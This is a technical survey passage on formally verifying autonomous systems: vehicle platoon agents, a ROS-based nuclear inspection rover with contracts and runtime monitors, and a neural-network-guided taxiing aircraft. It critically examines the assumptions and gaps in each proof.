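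To establish the timing property, the proof replaces A₁′ and A₂′ in (c) with the real programs. These contain no time limits and, by assumption, take no time to run. If the simplified agents also exchange the same messages and commands with the outside as the real programs do, the replacement changes nothing that φₜ can refer to. So S satisfies φₜ, and joining the two results with "and" completes the proof.

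A second theorem shows the opposite direction, that if S satisfies φₜ, so does the system with simplified agents. If the simplified system failed the check in Uppaal, S would therefore violate φₜ too.

### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem's three numbered conditions are not its only premises. The argument also needs the following:

- **Agent properties are local.** Each one concerns the beliefs, goals and actions of a single agent. "Whenever the newcomer believes it may change lane, X believes it has opened the gap" concerns two agents, so checking them one at a time would not establish it.
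- **No formula mixes time and belief.** With ◇≤5 for "within five seconds", the method can handle ◇≤5 finished ∧ B started, but not ◇≤5 B started. It therefore can't show that an agent notices within two seconds that the vehicle ahead is too close.
- **Agents compute in no time.** Kamali and colleagues justify this by saying that agents compute quickly. If each decision took a noticeable time, the upper bound of 90 seconds could be wrong, though adding the delay to the agent's automaton would repair the model.
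- **The simplified agents match the programs.** Condition (c) is about A₁′ and A₂′, and it establishes something about the real vehicles only if the real agents do nothing that the automata leave out.

The vehicle automata must also cover what real vehicles do, because removing time limits from an automaton can't add an outcome that its designers left out. In an early version of the AJPF check, every order to change lane led to a percept that the vehicle had changed lane, so the check didn't reveal that the agent had no plans for a failed lane change. Kamali and colleagues found the problem in simulation and corrected both the environment and the agent.

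They leave the controllers to control engineers. *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies* (Rashid, Siddique and Hasan, 2018) applies formal methods to platoon controllers.

### Does the automaton match the program?

In the 2016 version, Kamali and colleagues built the agent's automaton by hand. They then extracted temporal formulas describing its behaviour without the timing, and used AJPF to check them against the agent program. In their view, this at least shows that the automaton corresponds to the program's execution.

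If the formulas rule out everything that the automaton rules out, every behaviour of a program that satisfies them is also a behaviour of the automaton, which is enough for the proof. If they capture only some of the automaton's restrictions, the program can satisfy all of them and still behave in a way that the Uppaal analysis did not cover. The 2016 paper does not list the formulas.

The 2017 version has a more direct link. While AJPF explores the program, it builds a model of it, which here has 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions. An algorithm strips out internal beliefs and intentions, deletes the 650 states that are then empty, and merges equivalent ones, which leaves 174 states. Further reductions bring this down to 34. Kamali and colleagues then wrote the final automaton, with 29 locations, by hand. They had to, partly because AJPF can record a new belief and an action in the same state,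 whereas Uppaal needs two locations for them, and partly because the extracted model has no timing. They don't prove that this manual step preserved all the behaviours.

Dennis (2022), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, says the automaton leaves out edge cases, such as what an agent does when it receives an agreement it never requested. This omission is harmless as long as the leader and the radio never produce such a message, but the timing result then depends on that assumption too.

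If the automaton and the program differ, φₐ is still proved, because conditions (a) and (b) use the real program, but φₜ would describe a different agent. For example, if the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through a join, the program returns to manual control and makes a new request. If the automaton lacked that loop, Uppaal could verify the 90-second limit even though a real vehicle took three minutes.

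The leader's code is a bigger weakness in the verification. Dennis combines an AJPF result, that a vehicle never starts to join if it never believes the leader has agreed, with a Uppaal result, that the gap in the platoon is open whenever a vehicle receives an agreement. She concludes that no vehicle starts to join before the gap is open. That conclusion needs the W form of the AJPF property, and it needs the agent to believe in an agreement only when it has received one. It also depends on the leader's code, because the leader decides when to send the agreement. However, all the AJPF properties that Kamali and colleagues print concern followers, and they report no comparison between the leader's automaton and its program. The published guarantee that the gap is open before a vehicle starts to join is therefore established only for a model of the leader.

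Nguyen Van and Geihs (2021), in *Formal Verification of Multi-agent Plans for Vehicle Platooning*, replace the manual work with a program that translates agents' plans into Uppaal's format. The result depends on the translation being faithful, as it does when agents are translated directly into PRISM.

### Ten seconds or twenty?

The timing results depend on how long each action takes. Kamali and colleagues give 20 ± 5 seconds for changing lane, 10 ± 5 for setting the space between vehicles, and 10 ± 5 for approaching the vehicle ahead. These figures do not add up to the bounds they verified:

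| Part of joining | With the printed times | If setting the space takes 20 ± 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| X opens the gap | 5–15 s | 15–25 s |
| The driver changes lane | 15–25 s | 15–25 s |
| The newcomer approaches the vehicle ahead | 5–15 s | 5–15 s |
| X closes up again | 5–15 s | 15–25 s |
| Total | 30–70 s | 50–90 s |

Leaving involves setting the space once and changing lane. With the printed times, that takes 20 to 40 seconds, but the verified property gives 30 to 50. Again, 20 ± 5 seconds for setting the space would give exactly the verified bounds. With the printed times and no other delays, Uppaal would have rejected both properties, because a join could finish in 30 seconds and a departure in 20. So the model probably uses 20 ± 5 seconds, and the printed time is probably wrong. The journal version repeats the mismatch.

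Kamali and colleagues describe the times as parameters that one can adjust for different vehicles, so the slip does not undermine the method. But it would mislead an engineer who had to discharge the assumption. If the engineer's vehicles took 22 seconds to open a gap, the engineer would conclude from the text that the proof does not cover them, although it probably does.

This supports the complaint about opaque models. The times are assumptions about the external system, but they are built into a timed automaton rather than stated as premises of Theorem 1. Dennis words the property more usefully, saying that *given* certain times for spacing, lane changes and messages, a join finishes within the desired bounds. If the times were filled in, anyone could check that statement by adding them up.

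One of the times is also an assumption about how long the human driver takes to change lane. The model allows for this assumption failing, and the leader tells X to close up if the newcomer does not report success in time. A slow driver might still be moving into the gap, and then only X's own distance control would prevent a collision. Kamali and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it can be inferred from their description of the leader.

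### Messages that never arrive

Kamali and colleagues did not analyse lost messages with either tool. They say they can guarantee the joining and leaving procedures only when communication is reliable. They argue that a platoon with unreliable communication would dissolve anyway, which would stop any joining or leaving.

However, the verified agents lack procedures for dissolving a platoon and for keeping it safe during a temporary delay, which a platoon would need when an assumption failed. Kamali and colleagues left these procedures out because AJPF failed to verify any property once they added them. In the satellite work, AJPF's computational demands limited the percepts that each check covered, whereas here they limited the program itself.

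Other researchers model communication in more detail. *Towards Formal Analysis of Vehicle Platoons Using Actor Model* (2020) sets lower and upper bounds on network delay and checks whether a given vehicle keeps enough distance. Mallozzi and Sciancalepore, in *Formal verification of the on-the-fly vehicle platooning protocol*, use timed automata to check how vehicles pass messages along the platoon and negotiate which of them will lead.

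### Adding space

The original work also assumed that every lane change was safe. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, added a controller that checks for free space before a vehicle changes lanes. It uses two kinds of region on the road, reservations and claims. A vehicle's reservation is the space it needs to operate safely, which is its own length plus its stopping distance. A claim is like a turn signal and marks the space the vehicle would move into.

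When the agent orders a lane change, the spatial controller claims space in the new lane. If the claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation, the controller waits for a limited time and then gives up. If the space is free, the controller turns the claim into a reservation, so the vehicle holds space in both lanes while it moves across. After the move, the controller releases the space in the old lane.

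Kamali, Linker and Fisher extend the idea behind Theorem 1 from two aspects to three. They check timing with simplified agents and spatial controllers, and they check space with simplified agents and vehicle controllers. Using Uppaal on a leader and four vehicles, they show that the new controller causes no deadlock, that vehicles can still join and leave, and that the time bounds stay the same. Waiting for free space doesn't extend these bounds because it uses part of the time already allowed for changing lane.

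They did not run AJPF again, because the new controller exchanges the same sequences of commands and replies with the agent as before. A modular method should make such reruns unnecessary. But they say in one place that the agent code is unchanged and in another that they reused it "with only minor changes", which they do not describe. Strictly, even a minor change to the program would require a new AJPF run.

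For the main safety property, that no two reservations ever overlap, they reused an earlier proof by Linker in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. It has two assumptions:

- All vehicles keep their distance from those in front and behind.
- No vehicle turns a claim into a reservation while the claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation.

The spatial controller ensures that the second assumption holds for vehicles in the platoon, because it can create a reservation only when the space is free. The assumption is still needed for all other traffic. Kamali, Linker and Fisher do not elaborate on the first assumption.

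The first assumption appears to be false for an ordinary platoon, although this is an inference from their definitions and the distances in the 2016 paper. A vehicle that travels at 25 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 39 metres to stop. If its reservation includes all of that distance and it follows five metres behind another vehicle, the two vehicles' reservations overlap. X's reservation would also cover the whole 17-metre gap that X has opened, so the spatial controller would refuse every attempt to join there. Uppaal could not detect this because its model of the road contains no distances. The model allows an overlap to occur or not whenever a vehicle holds a claim.

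One could repair the definition by counting only the distance a vehicle needs beyond the stopping distance of the one ahead, as in the cruise control proof. The reservation would then depend on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, so the proof would need another assumption.

Kamali, Linker and Fisher contrast their approach with assume-guarantee reasoning. They keep a simplified version of a component in every check instead of replacing the component with a written guarantee. This leaves more states to search and keeps many of the assumptions inside the automata, but nobody has to work out contracts, and each aspect can have its own notation and tool. Müller and colleagues, by contrast, have to express every component in one logic.

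## A nuclear inspection rover with a contract for every software part

The earlier cases divided each system into one decision-maker and its external system. Most robots run many programs, however, and a mistake in any of them can undermine a result about the agent. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2022; last revised August 2026) therefore gives a contract to every program that matters and provides rules for combining the contracts. The approach is for robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a popular framework for robot software.

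A ROS program consists of nodes, separate programs that each have their own job, such as reading a sensor or planning a path. Nodes exchange messages through named channels called topics. A node publishes messages to a topic, and every node subscribed to it receives them.

### Four techniques for a Mars rover

The contracts address a problem left over from an earlier study by Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, which added a GWENDOLEN agent to a ROS simulation of Curiosity, NASA's Mars rover. Controllers on Earth make most of the real rover's decisions, although a message takes 4 to 24 minutes to arrive. The simulated rover patrols a few waypoints by itself, skips any with high radiation, and should not open its arm or mast in strong wind.

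No single tool suited the whole system, so Cardoso and colleagues used four:

- AJPF checked the agent program. One property was that whenever the agent orders a move to waypoint A, it eventually believes it is there.
- Dafny checked how the agent responds to its surroundings. Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes conditions next to the code and an automatic theorem prover checks them. Here it proved that the rover selects no action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready.
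- FDR4, a model checker for a notation called CSP, checked the messages between the agent and the programs that drive the hardware. One property was that a program that sends the arm a goal eventually receives a result.
- Runtime monitors checked during the simulation that the surroundings matched the Dafny model, for instance that wind speed and radiation were always positive.

These results are about different models in different notations. No rule leads from a CSP event to an agent's belief, so the AJPF result cannot build on the FDR4 result that a reply always comes, even though that result seems useful because the agent needs news of its arrival. Cardoso and colleagues left linking the results to future work. The same five researchers, joined by Dennis, later proposed contracts as the link.

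### From a ROS program to four contracts

Their new example is a Jackal, a small wheeled rover, which inspects 12 waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store. It measures the radiation at each one. When it has finished, or if it finds dangerous radiation, it returns to the exit, which is waypoint 0. The method has five steps:

1. Reduce the ROS program to a model that contains only the critical nodes.
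2. Write a contract for each node in the model.
3. Combine the contracts by rules of logic to derive properties of the whole system.
4. Verify each node against its contract, using whatever technique suits it.
5. Generate runtime monitors from the contracts.

The last two steps can happen in parallel, and a problem at any step may send the engineer back to an earlier one.

ROS can automatically draw a graph of all its nodes, but the graph is often too large to work with. Luckcuck and colleagues remove nodes that come from libraries with a good record, merge related nodes, and add programs that run outside ROS, such as the agent. This leaves four nodes for the Jackal. Removing a node amounts to assuming that it works, and no contract includes that assumption.

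Engineers write the contracts in the ROS Contract Language (RCL), a plain-text form of first-order logic, which is the logic of "and", "if", "for all" and "there exists". They also name the topic that carries each input and output. The VANDA tool checks the contract's syntax.

| Node | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | None | It outputs exactly one position |
| Navigation | It receives exactly one position | It reports that the robot is at a point exactly when the agent's command is to move there and Localisation gives that position |
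| Radiation Sensor | The reading is not negative | When told to inspect a waypoint, it confirms the inspection and reports green below 120, orange from 120 and red from 250 |
| Agent | The radiation status is green, orange or red | It follows the three rules below |

The agent's guarantee consists of these rules, in which orange and red both count as dangerous:

1. If the robot is at a waypoint it has inspected and the radiation is not dangerous, go to the next waypoint, or to the exit if there is no next one.
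2. If the robot is at a waypoint it has not inspected, inspect it.
3. If the radiation is dangerous or there are no more waypoints, go to the exit.

A contract describes what a node does with a stream of messages. If the next input satisfies the assumption, then eventually the node will have taken that input off its input stream and put an output that satisfies the guarantee on its output stream. In short:

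assume(input) ⇒ ◇guarantee(output)

Luckcuck and colleagues use "eventually" because they don't know exactly how long a node takes to run. An engineer could later replace the word with a time limit. Each input leads to at most one output, so the contracts don't deal well with bursts of data.

### Nodes in sequence

The simplest rule applies when one node's output is the next node's input. For two nodes, it is:

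- assume₁ ⇒ ◇guarantee₁
- assume₂ ⇒ ◇guarantee₂
- guarantee₁ ⇒ assume₂
- therefore assume₁ ⇒ ◇guarantee₂

Luckcuck and colleagues don't work this rule through on the Jackal, but Localisation and Navigation make a good example. Localisation has no assumption, so it eventually outputs exactly one position. That is what Navigation assumes, so Navigation eventually produces an output that satisfies its own guarantee. The rule merges the two steps into a single "eventually", as in the message chain between the two rescue robots. (Strictly, Navigation also receives the agent's commands, so Localisation supplies only part of its input. The argument still works because Navigation assumes nothing about the commands.)

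The example also shows how little these two contracts guarantee. Localisation must output exactly one position, but that position need not be correct. If it reported the exit every time, it would satisfy its contract, and Navigation could satisfy its own by relying on that report. None of the Jackal's four contracts contains anything like the search robot's movement assumption.

### Branching and merging

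In a branch, one node feeds several others. Luckcuck and colleagues illustrate this with a different rover, which doesn't use ROS. A component that chooses the rover's goal feeds two planners, one for routes to the charging station and one for all other routes. If the first component's guarantee implies the assumptions of both planners, the rule concludes:

assume(goal) ⇒ (◇guarantee(charging) ∧ ◇guarantee(other))

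Each planner has its own "eventually", so the two may deliver at different times.

In a merge, several nodes feed one. If the guarantees of nodes 1 and 2 together imply the assumption of node 3, the rule lets us conclude that assume₁ ∧ assume₂ ⇒ ◇guarantee₃. But the first two contracts give only ◇guarantee₁ and ◇guarantee₂, while node 3 needs both guarantees to hold at the same time. As the example of the crawling survivor showed, ◇p and ◇q do not imply ◇(p ∧ q).

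On the Jackal, let p be Navigation's report that the robot is at waypoint 4, and let q be the Radiation Sensor's confirmation that it has inspected waypoint 4. The agent's first rule sends the robot onwards only when p and q are true at the same time. If the arrival report disappears one second before the confirmation comes, the rule never applies, even though p and q have each been true.

Luckcuck and colleagues therefore assume that outputs persist once a node has generated them. If p stays true from the tenth second and q from the eleventh, both are true from the eleventh second on. In symbols, ◇□p and ◇□q together imply ◇(p ∧ q). They state this assumption in the text accompanying the rule, not among its premises, and make the user responsible for ensuring that it is true.

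The Jackal's contracts seem to break it, although Luckcuck and colleagues don't discuss this. Navigation reports arrival at a point if and only if the agent's command is to move to that point. After the robot arrives, the agent commands it to inspect. If that command also reaches Navigation, as the contract allows, Navigation has to withdraw its arrival report, possibly before the inspection is complete.

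Persistence can also leave the agent with out-of-date information. For example, a green status from waypoint 4 may still be available when the robot reaches waypoint 5.

### Feedback loops

Messages on the Jackal travel in a loop. The agent sends commands to Navigation and the Radiation Sensor, which send back the reports that determine its next command. Luckcuck and colleagues derive a fourth rule, for loops, from the other three. It requires every node in the loop to finish and produce a correct result for each input. They also assume that no contracts depend on each other circularly, and they leave loop invariants to future work.

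So the rules cover components that pass messages in a loop, but not guarantees that depend on each other, like those of the two robots that had to lift a beam. The rules apply to the Jackal because the contracts for Navigation and the Radiation Sensor include no assumptions about the agent's commands.

To see how widely the approach might apply, Luckcuck and colleagues went through 56 papers on the verification of autonomous systems. They judged that it would work for the systems in 20 of them. Another 20 involved swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar parts, which the rules can't describe.

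### What the rules prove about the rover

Luckcuck and colleagues apply the merge rule to Navigation, the Radiation Sensor and the agent. They first have to show that the guarantees of the other two nodes imply the agent's assumption that the radiation status is green, orange or red. This is immediate, because the status has no other possible values. The result is:

(exactly one position ∧ 0 ≤ reading) ⇒ ◇guarantee(agent)

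Given a single position and a valid radiation reading, the agent eventually issues a command that follows its three rules. Luckcuck and colleagues say these rules support the mission's requirements. One requirement is that the robot eventually inspects every waypoint, unless high radiation ends the mission first.

The derivation falls well short of proving that requirement. No contract guarantees that the robot moves. Navigation's contract covers what Navigation reports once the robot is at its destination, but not whether the robot ever gets there, so a Jackal with jammed wheels could satisfy all four contracts. In the part of the agent's program that Luckcuck and colleagues publish, the only response to a failed move is to print the word "Failure". Even if every move succeeded, visiting 12 waypoints would repeat the loop of messages, so the proof would need an induction over the waypoints.

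The rover with two planners shows how such gaps arise. In an earlier analysis of that rover, engineers wrote down the requirement that it never runs out of battery, and a tool checked that the component contracts implied it. With their own rules, Luckcuck and colleagues could derive only that the rover recharges fully when it needs to. They regard this as a trade-off for flexibility, since their rules need no target and may reveal properties that nobody expected. But when a proof has a target, a missing premise makes it fail, which is how the case of the crawling survivor was found. Without a target, the derivation ends with a weaker conclusion, and someone has to notice that it is too weak. People also currently apply the rules by hand.

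### A different technique for each node

Luckcuck and colleagues then verified the four nodes separately.

| Node | Technique | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Reading the code | Its messages have room for only one position |
| Navigation | 47 simulated journeys | The robot stopped 21.4 cm from its target on average |
| Radiation Sensor | Proof by hand | Each range of readings gives the right colour |
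| Agent | AJPF | The program satisfies temporal versions of its three rules |

They read Localisation's code instead of testing it because the simulated sensors have no noise, so a test would have shown little. For a regulator, they suggest tests on a physical robot.

For Navigation, they sent the robot to random points and measured how far from each point it stopped. They had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres and concluded that the node meets its contract. The average is within the tolerance, but in the worst run the robot stopped 43 centimetres away. Even if the tolerance applies to each coordinate separately, it allows an error of at most 35 centimetres, so at least one run failed, and a contract is supposed to hold in every run. The paper also gives a standard deviation of 4 millimetres. The best run, at 8 centimetres, and the worst make it at least 3.7 centimetres, so they probably meant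 4 centimetres. The runs did test whether the robot reaches its destination, which is more useful than what the contract specifies.

The Radiation Sensor's program is a short series of comparisons, and the proof checks each branch. The full proofs in the appendix set the limits between colours at 10 and 20 instead of 120 and 250, but the reasoning is the same for any limits. However, the printed program never sends the confirmation that the robot has inspected the waypoint, and Luckcuck and colleagues treat reading the radiation there as equivalent.

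As with the search robot's squares, the agent's first two rules had to be split up, with a separate property for each waypoint. The properties refer to waypoints by number because AJPF's language copes badly with coordinates. With shortened names, the first version of the second rule was:

□((B arrived(i) ∧ ¬B danger) ⇒ ◇D inspect)

The action `inspect` doesn't name a waypoint, so an agent that skipped waypoint 4 would still satisfy the property for waypoint 4 when it inspected waypoint 5. Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and verified a second version, in which the agent eventually believes that it has inspected the waypoint. The flaw in the first version is the only fault they describe, and it was in a property rather than in the rover's software. The second version is also weak, because the program adds the belief as soon as it has ordered the inspection, just as the search robot recorded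 its moves. The result therefore doesn't depend on the sensor.

Contracts also make it possible to replace a node. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second agent in Dafny and proved that it satisfies conditions modelled on the same contract, though a programmer would still have to rewrite the agent as a ROS node. Their condition for moving on is weaker than the contract's, because it requires a command to go to *some* waypoint rather than the next one. A different agent could therefore pass the Dafny check and still break the contract.

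### No formal link between contract and tool

That mismatch illustrates the method's main weakness, which Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge. The contracts are not formally linked to the verification of the nodes. Instead, someone reads the contract and decides what to prove or test. This allows any verification technique, including tests for a neural network that no prover could handle, but it does not guarantee that the verified property is the one in the contract.

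The agent's third rule shows how far apart they can be. The paper does not mention the problem, but it is visible in the formula, which has this structure:

for every number i: (danger ∨ there is no waypoint i + 1) ⇒ go to the exit

Nothing in the formula connects i to the robot's current waypoint. Since there is never a waypoint 13, the condition is always true for i = 12, and the formula requires the robot to go to the exit as soon as the mission starts, so an agent that works properly breaks this contract at the first waypoint.

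The second and third rules can also conflict. If the radiation status is orange when the robot arrives at a new waypoint, one rule requires it to inspect and the other requires it to leave, but the agent can issue only one command.

AJPF did not reveal either fault, because the people who wrote its properties worked from the intended meaning of the rules. Their property about the last waypoint applies only when the robot has arrived at waypoint 12, and their version of the second rule applies only when the agent believes there is no danger. These properties are sensible, but they differ from the contract, which the derivation about the whole system uses. The rules for combining contracts couldn't reveal the faults either, since no other node's assumption depends on what the agent guarantees.

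### Monitors generated from the contracts

To address the missing link, Luckcuck and colleagues generate runtime monitors directly from the contracts. If the person who verified a node misread its contract, a monitor should still detect when the node breaks it.

VANDA translates each guarantee into a specification language for monitors and lists the topics to watch. An existing tool, ROSMonitoring, then adds the monitors to the robot's software. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) explains that each monitor intercepts messages between nodes and passes them to an oracle, a component that checks whether they satisfy the specification. For example, the agent's second rule becomes a condition to check repeatedly: the robot is not at waypoint i, or it has inspected waypoint i, or the command is to inspect waypoint i. When a monitor finds a violation, it publishes an error message that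 the system can react to.

Over 30 runs, Luckcuck and colleagues found that the monitors made a negligible difference to the time the Jackal took to complete its tour. They had to make the agent publish some of its beliefs, such as which waypoint it is at, because a monitor can read only messages. The monitor therefore compares the agent's commands with where the agent *believes* it is.

The printed monitor does not match the contract, even though automatic translation should remove the risk of misreading. Its version of the first rule leaves out the condition that the robot has already inspected the waypoint. Read as ordinary logic, it requires the robot to move on from a green waypoint while the second rule still requires an inspection. Its version of the third rule leaves out the case in which there are no more waypoints, which is the faulty part of the contract. Luckcuck and colleagues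 report how long the runs took but not the monitors' verdicts, so the monitors they ran may have been different from the printed one. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), who generate monitors from requirements in structured English in *Monitoring ROS2*, warn that errors in the monitoring software threaten the whole mission.

No translation can remove another limit, which is that a monitor can never establish that an output won't eventually appear, as the contracts guarantee it will. If the Radiation Sensor stops replying, it sends no message that breaks its guarantee, so its monitor reports no violation. Luckcuck and colleagues claim that the system-level property holds as long as no monitor reports a violation. This claim is too strong because the property itself contains an "eventually".

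VANDA's monitors watch topics but not services, the request-and-reply messages that many ROS programs use. In *A ROS Adapter for RTLola*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe an adapter that connects monitors to both, which they have used on an unmanned aircraft.

VANDA generates monitors for guarantees but not for assumptions. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that monitoring both would often duplicate work. For example, Navigation's assumption follows from Localisation's guarantee, so a monitor on Localisation covers it. Monitors on guarantees don't cover assumptions about the hardware or surroundings, though, because no node guarantees those. Suppose a broken detector sends the Radiation Sensor a reading of −5. The printed program compares the number with 120 and reports green. The guarantee doesn't cover negative readings, so the monitor raises no alarm and the robot drives on.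 The monitors in the Curiosity study would have caught this reading, because they also checked that the radiation level was positive. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that their monitors can't tell a failed assumption from a broken guarantee, and say the method would allow VANDA to generate monitors for assumptions too. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) already distinguishes failed assumptions from broken guarantees for software agents based on language models.

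## An aircraft guided by a neural network, and the assumption its vision must meet

Most of the earlier conclusions about what a machine really does depend on accurate sensors. Engineers can test the accuracy of a pressure gauge or a radiation detector. A camera is harder to test, because a neural network usually has to turn its pictures into positions. Such a network computes positions using thousands or millions of numbers learned from example pictures, rather than rules that a person wrote.

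TaxiNet is a neural network from an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera picture, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line, and a controller steers using these two estimates. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analysed the rest of the system, without the network, to compute what the network has to get right for the aircraft to stay on the taxiway.

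### Two halves of an aircraft

The analysis divides the system into M₁, the controller and the motion of the aircraft, and M₂, the network and its camera. The property P requires that the aircraft never stray more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. By the rule used for the search robot, the whole system satisfies P if M₁ satisfies P under an assumption A and M₂ satisfies A.

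Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked M₁ with perfect estimates and found no errors, so any remaining danger comes from the network or the camera. They then let the estimates take any value at any time, much as AJPF lets any percept arrive. With these unrestricted estimates, the aircraft can leave the taxiway, and the task is to find which sequences of estimates cause this.

### The least that the network must do

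The simplest assumption, that every estimate is correct, is enough for safety but stronger than necessary, because many wrong estimates lead to the same steering command as the right one. The weakest assumption rules out only the dangerous behaviour. Formally, M₂ satisfies it exactly when M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

An invented example shows how to compute it. A cleaning machine works on a platform with two lanes, an inner one beside a wall and an outer one beside a drop. It starts in the inner lane. A network classifies a picture as "inner" or "outer", and the controller moves the machine towards the other lane.

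| True lane | Network's output | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | "inner" | Move out | Outer lane |
| Inner | "outer" | Move in | Stays in the inner lane, against the wall |
| Outer | "outer" | Move in | Inner lane |
| Outer | "inner" | Move out | Tips over the edge, then falls |

The algorithm needs only this table, which is M₁, and the property that the machine never falls:

1. Combine M₁ with the property, so that a fall leads to an error state. Choose an interface, here the network's outputs, and hide all other events.
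2. Move the error backwards across events that the network cannot prevent. A machine that tips will fall, and after the output "inner" in the outer lane, the controller makes it tip. The error therefore now comes directly after that output.
3. Merge the situations that the same sequence of outputs can lead to. If one of them is the error, treat the merged situation as the error. In this example each sequence leads to a single lane, so there is nothing to merge.
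4. If some output has no transition from some state, add one to a "sink" state that permits everything. M₁ never behaves in this way, so there is no need to restrict it.
5. Delete the error state and every transition into it.

Two states remain: the inner lane, where the network may output "inner" or "outer", and the outer lane, where it may output only "outer". Since an "inner" output always takes the machine to the outer lane, the assumption is that the network never outputs "inner" twice in a row.

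A perfect network satisfies this rule, but so does a broken one that always outputs "outer", even though all its outputs are false. The broken network holds the machine against the wall, where it is safe but cleans only one lane. P is a safety property, so the weakest assumption for it doesn't require the machine to do anything useful.

Step 3 matters when M₁ is less predictable. Suppose the floor is slippery, and a machine ordered to move inward sometimes stays in the outer lane. After the outputs "inner" and "outer", it could be in either lane. Another "inner" would be harmless in one lane and fatal in the other, so the algorithm forbids it. Further "outer" outputs don't settle which lane the machine is in, so the assumption permits only "outer" from then on. Even a perfect network violates this assumption once the machine is back in the inner lane, because it correctly outputs "inner".

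Adding the true lane to the interface solves this. The assumption then requires only that the network not output "inner" when the machine is in the outer lane. Păsăreanu and colleagues show that leaving events out of the interface can make the assumption stricter but never weaker, and that in some systems it leaves no safe sequence. The assumption is therefore the weakest possible only for a given interface.

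The algorithm is adapted from older work on software components, which moved errors back only across hidden events. The new version also moves errors back across changes in the aircraft's true position, because the network observes that position through the camera but cannot block changes to it.

### Seven states for a taxiway

In the smallest model of the aircraft, its position is in the left, middle or right band of the taxiway, with boundaries 2.7 metres from the centre line. Its heading is left, straight or right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The controller can steer left, steer right or go straight, and the aircraft starts in the middle, heading straight.

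If the aircraft is in the right band and heading right, it must steer left at once or it will leave the taxiway. Three of the nine possible estimates produce that command: the correct one and two mistaken ones, "right band, heading straight" and "middle band, heading right". Those two mistakes are therefore harmless here. With any of the other six estimates, the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

A second algorithm takes the version of the assumption that includes the aircraft's true position and heading, and extracts a rule like this for each combination of the two. If the network obeys all the rules, it satisfies the assumption. Engineers can test each rule on single pictures, without running a whole journey. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner was using the rules to work out requirements for the network. The rules are easy for a person to read and dispute, which is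 what Dennis and colleagues wanted from written assumptions.

The assumption itself is harder to read when the model has more detail. These are the sizes for an interface that contains only the estimates:

| Position bands | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 7 | 495 | 19 | 0.10 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.40 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

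Păsăreanu and colleagues call the assumptions small and understandable. That is true of an assumption with seven states, but few people would read one with 301. A program can still follow an assumption of that size while the aircraft moves.

### Why the second premise has no proof

Proving that M₂ satisfies the assumption would require showing that the network gives a permitted estimate for every picture the camera could take at every position. That requires a mathematical description of all those pictures, including ones taken in low sun or rain, or with worn paint or a dirty lens, and no such description exists. Tools that verify neural networks are also limited to networks of modest size. Teuber and colleagues could check their networks for cars and aircraft because the inputs were a few numbers, such as distance and speed.

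For TaxiNet the premise also appears to be false. Păsăreanu and colleagues print how often the network made each mistake on a set of test pictures. By these figures, when the aircraft is in the right band and heading right, about 26 per cent of the estimates are ones that the assumption forbids. (This is a calculation from their rates, which treat errors in position and heading as independent.)

They therefore enforce the assumption with a runtime monitor instead of proving it. The monitor receives each estimate before the controller acts on it and follows the matching transition in the assumption. If no transition matches, the monitor aborts the run. The model checker PRISM confirmed that the model with this monitor never violates either part of P, and this result holds for any network, however inaccurate its estimates.

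The drawback is that an inaccurate network keeps stopping the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated how likely the monitor is to intervene with two versions of the network. The probability approaches 1 for both as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. With the printed rates, the probability is already about 8 per cent by the second estimate. An aircraft on the centre line and heading straight turns right by mistake 29 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of the next estimates are then forbidden.

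The model also ends when the monitor aborts, so it does not cover what the aircraft does next. Braking to a halt is probably acceptable on a taxiway, but an aircraft in the air would need a different fallback and a separate proof that that fallback is safe.

### What the monitor cannot detect

The table of sizes suggests how the monitor can protect the aircraft using only estimates, without pictures or true positions. With three bands, there are nine combinations of position and heading. Under the printed rules of motion, the aircraft can reach seven of them, and the assumption also has seven states. The two numbers match in every model that Păsăreanu and colleagues tried, though they remark only that the assumption's size seems to grow in proportion to the number of possible estimates.

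Judging from their code, the explanation is that the monitor works out the position by dead reckoning. It begins at the known starting point. Each estimate determines a command, and a given command always moves the model aircraft in the same way, so the monitor's state is the aircraft's true position if the model is exact.

If the camera froze on a picture taken in the middle of the taxiway, the network would output "middle band, heading straight" forever, and the controller would keep going straight ahead. The monitor would permit this, because in the model an aircraft that starts straight and never steers stays on the line. A real aircraft would slowly drift off the taxiway in a crosswind or with unevenly inflated tyres, and the monitor would never intervene. A wrong starting position would cause the same kind of error.

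Păsăreanu and colleagues claim that their approach implicitly covers all possible environmental conditions. This is true for the camera images, since the network's estimates may be arbitrarily wrong. But wind and wet ground also act on the wheels, and the motion model omits them. Unlike the explicit assumption about the network, the assumption that commands have exact effects is implicit in a dozen lines of code for M₁. If the model included drift, the monitor could no longer track the aircraft's position, as with the slippery floor, and would have to forbid more and more estimates unless a second sensor supplied the true position.

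### Error rates in place of an assumption

The same research group also analysed the aircraft while allowing for errors in its vision. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replace the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates and calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

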